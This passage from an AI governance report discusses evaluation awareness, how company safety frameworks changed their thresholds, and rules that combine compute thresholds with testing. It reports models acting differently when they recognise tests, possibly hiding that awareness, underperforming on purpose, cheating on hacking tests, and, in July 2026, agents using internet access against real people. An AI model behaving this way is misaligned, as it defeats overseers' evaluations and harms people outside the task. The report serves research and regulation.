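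Other evidence suggests that awareness of being tested sometimes changes what models do. Anthropic examined the internal workings of its models during safety audits and judged that this awareness had shaped a choice in 43% of the transcripts for Mythos 5.2, compared with 32% to 36% for three earlier models. But cheema (2026) points out in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of whether this made the model behave better or worse, or by how much.

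peralice (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, offers a tentative measurement from one test designed to tempt models into cheating. When the instructions included a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark, Claude Fable 5.2 cheated in 7% of runs, compared with 34% without it. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the line made little difference (53% compared with 57%).

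OpenAI's *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compared six models in safety tests and in real use, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference, but correct and incorrect descriptions of what the test was for moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A safety test can therefore make a model look more dangerous than it is if the model misunderstands the task.

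*Chinese AI models are learning to detect safety tests* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Kimi K2.6 and DeepSeek V4 Pro can recognise tests, as American models can. Testers cannot rely on models to mention this awareness. Forkast reports that Apollo Research, a testing organisation, found that GPT-5.6 Sol expressed awareness of being tested in 16% of samples, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may have been less aware, or may only have written about it less. In May, Apollo Research (2026) had warned that more capable models would probably be better at concealing their awareness.

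Realistic tests can make it harder for AI models to recognize that they are being tested. In a 2025 case study, four leading models did little better than chance at telling simulated coding sessions from real ones. The newest models are better at recognizing tests, and testers will need real usage data to keep up. Most of that data belongs to the AI companies.

Most of these findings come from tests of whether a model would do something harmful. Capability-based rules more often depend on whether it could, and a model cannot fake an ability that it lacks. It could underperform on purpose, so a low score deserves less trust than a high one. High scores need checking too, because AISI found that every model in a July 2026 analysis sometimes tried to cheat on AISI's hacking tests. OpenAI made a similar point about good behaviour six days after publishing its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026),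 adding that an absence of observed failures does not establish that a model is reliable in other settings.

### What companies changed in their own frameworks

AI companies have the longest record of revising capability-based rules. Their frameworks include OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. The table shows how their capability thresholds changed from the first versions to 2025.

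| Company | Version | Capability thresholds |
| --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI | December 2023 | Cybersecurity, weapons of mass destruction, persuasion and autonomy, with four levels each |
| OpenAI | April 2025 | Kept cybersecurity; limited weapons to biological and chemical; dropped persuasion; replaced autonomy with AI self-improvement; cut the levels to two |
| Anthropic | September 2023 | Greater risk of catastrophic misuse, or early signs of autonomy |
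| Anthropic | October 2024 | Reworded misuse as help with weapons for people with basic technical training; replaced autonomy with automation of AI research |
| Anthropic | March 2025 | Added help for state weapons programmes; split the AI research threshold in two |
| Google DeepMind | May 2024 | Autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and AI research |
| Google DeepMind | February 2025 | Widened biosecurity to other weapons of mass destruction; dropped autonomy; added deception of overseers |
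| Google DeepMind | September 2025 | Added harmful manipulation |

OpenAI said it wanted the framework to cover only new, measurable and severe risks whose harm would be immediate or irreversible. OpenAI would handle persuasion through its rules on model behaviour and customer use, such as its ban on using its products for political campaigning. Five months later, Google DeepMind added manipulation to its framework. OpenAI signed the EU Code, which requires signatories to assess manipulation in any case.

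Anthropic first treated signs of autonomy in a model as grounds for stronger safeguards. In October 2024 it made them a reason for more testing instead, and required the safeguards once a model could do an entry-level researcher's work or greatly speed up AI progress.

The definitions have therefore changed as well as the tests. Help with biological weapons has been the most stable threshold. All three companies have kept it in some form, and most of the rewording concerned who receives the help and how much. Thresholds for autonomy and AI research have changed most, probably because nobody had settled what harm those capabilities would cause. This supports the idea that thresholds naming a danger need less revision over time, but only where people already understand the danger.

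The tests became outdated faster than any of the definitions. When Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026, it reported that the model had outgrown most of its automated tests of AI research ability. It relied partly on a survey of 16 employees, none of whom thought the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. The threshold had not changed, but staff opinion is weaker evidence than a test, and these staff were judging their own employer's model. Arguments over this area have continued. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a review of Anthropic's latest safety report, has a section titled "We Are Being Gaslit Here About Autonomy Threat Model 2". Autonomy Threat Model 2 is Anthropic's name for the danger from automated research.

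Companies loosened their rules most in what they promised to do when a model reached a capability threshold. In April 2025 OpenAI reserved the right to relax its safeguards if a competitor released a high-risk model without comparable ones. In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its promise to pause development if its safeguards were not ready. It argued that a pause by one careful company would not help if others continued, and that tests often could not show clearly whether a model had passed a threshold. Competition had weakened these commitments even where the threshold definitions stayed the same. A company's own framework cannot prevent that, but a law that binds every developer could.

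### Compute first, then tests

Regulators can combine the two kinds of rule by using training compute to decide who must be tested and the test results to decide what duties follow. Heim and Koessler favour a version of this, as do Erben and colleagues. The companies already use compute to time their tests. In their first frameworks, OpenAI promised to retest whenever "effective compute" (training compute adjusted for better methods) had doubled, Anthropic promised to do so after a fourfold increase, and Google DeepMind after a sixfold one.

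A combined rule might work as follows:

1. A developer notifies the regulator when it plans to exceed the compute threshold, and protects the model against theft during training.
2. Before release, an approved tester runs a set of tests for each named harm.
3. If the model reaches the pass mark for one harm, the developer must meet the safeguards for that harm. If it reaches none, the developer has only to keep records and retest later.
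4. The regulator can order tests of a smaller model when it has evidence of a dangerous ability.

The AI Act lacks the third step for models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, because all the systemic-risk duties apply unless the provider wins an exemption. The duties allow for differences in risk, but a provider has to do the full assessment to show them.

Vanschoren proposes a related design in which a cheap capability test replaces compute as the first filter. All general-purpose models would take general benchmarks and some quick tests for manipulation and loss of control. Models that did well on the benchmarks, and any intended for sensitive uses such as medical diagnosis, would then take more expensive safety tests.

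This filter would exempt a model with modest general scores from further testing unless the model showed signs of manipulation or loss of control or had a sensitive use. Yet Vanschoren argues that a model well behind the frontier can still help with cyberattacks or nuclear weapons. A regulator could close this gap by adding short tests of hacking and weapons capabilities to the first round.

#### How much a compute filter would miss

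The table uses the companion study's scores to show what happens if compute is checked first. It applies the study's illustrative pass mark of 0.99 and the EU's threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The compute figure for DeepSeek-V3 is an estimate based on its 37 billion active parameters and 14.8 trillion training tokens.

| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Score | Above the compute threshold? | Above the pass mark? |
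| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 3.8 × 10^25 | 0.52 | Yes | No |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 7.9 × 10^24 | 1.11 | No | Yes |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 3.3 × 10^24 | 1.83 | No | Yes |

A combined rule would have released Llama 3.1 from the heavier duties after testing, but it would never have required testing for the two Chinese models. Capability tests can exempt models that the compute threshold covers unnecessarily, but they can't catch models that fall below it. These scores measure general ability, so they do not show that the two Chinese models were dangerous.

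Lowering the compute threshold would bring such models into testing. This would cost less than it would under the present Act, because models that scored low on the capability tests would face few further duties. The regulator would still need more testers, since hundreds of models were probably trained with more than 10^23 FLOP. Alternatively, it could test the strongest open models as they appear, whatever their size, because nobody can withdraw them after release.

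#### What developers and testers would face

Developers would object that they could not plan for duties that depend on test results, because a result might arrive days before a planned release. A company could reduce this uncertainty by testing intermediate versions, and a regulator could help by publishing the pass marks early. Some duties have to apply before the final test. If a model turns out to be very good at hacking, it would be too late to start securing it against theft after that test, so the compute threshold has to trigger those protections on its own.

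Thorough safety tests are also expensive, according to Vanschoren, who suggests shared testing facilities and open-source tests to reduce the burden on individual developers. Open tests are the easiest to train on, so a regulator would still need some private questions. AI Luminate, a set of safety tests from the industry group MLCommons, mixes public and private questions for this reason.

A legal duty that depends on a test also depends on someone being available to run it. In July 2026, AI agents that AISI was testing for hacking ability used their internet access to act against real people. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes how it paused its highest-risk hacking tests and resumed most testing only around 1 October, after tightening internet access and adding live monitoring. If the law had required AISI's test before any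 release, developers would have had to wait or release without it. A combined rule therefore needs more than one approved tester and a default for when none is available. The safer default is to apply the full duties until there is a result, which also gives developers a reason to have their models tested promptly.
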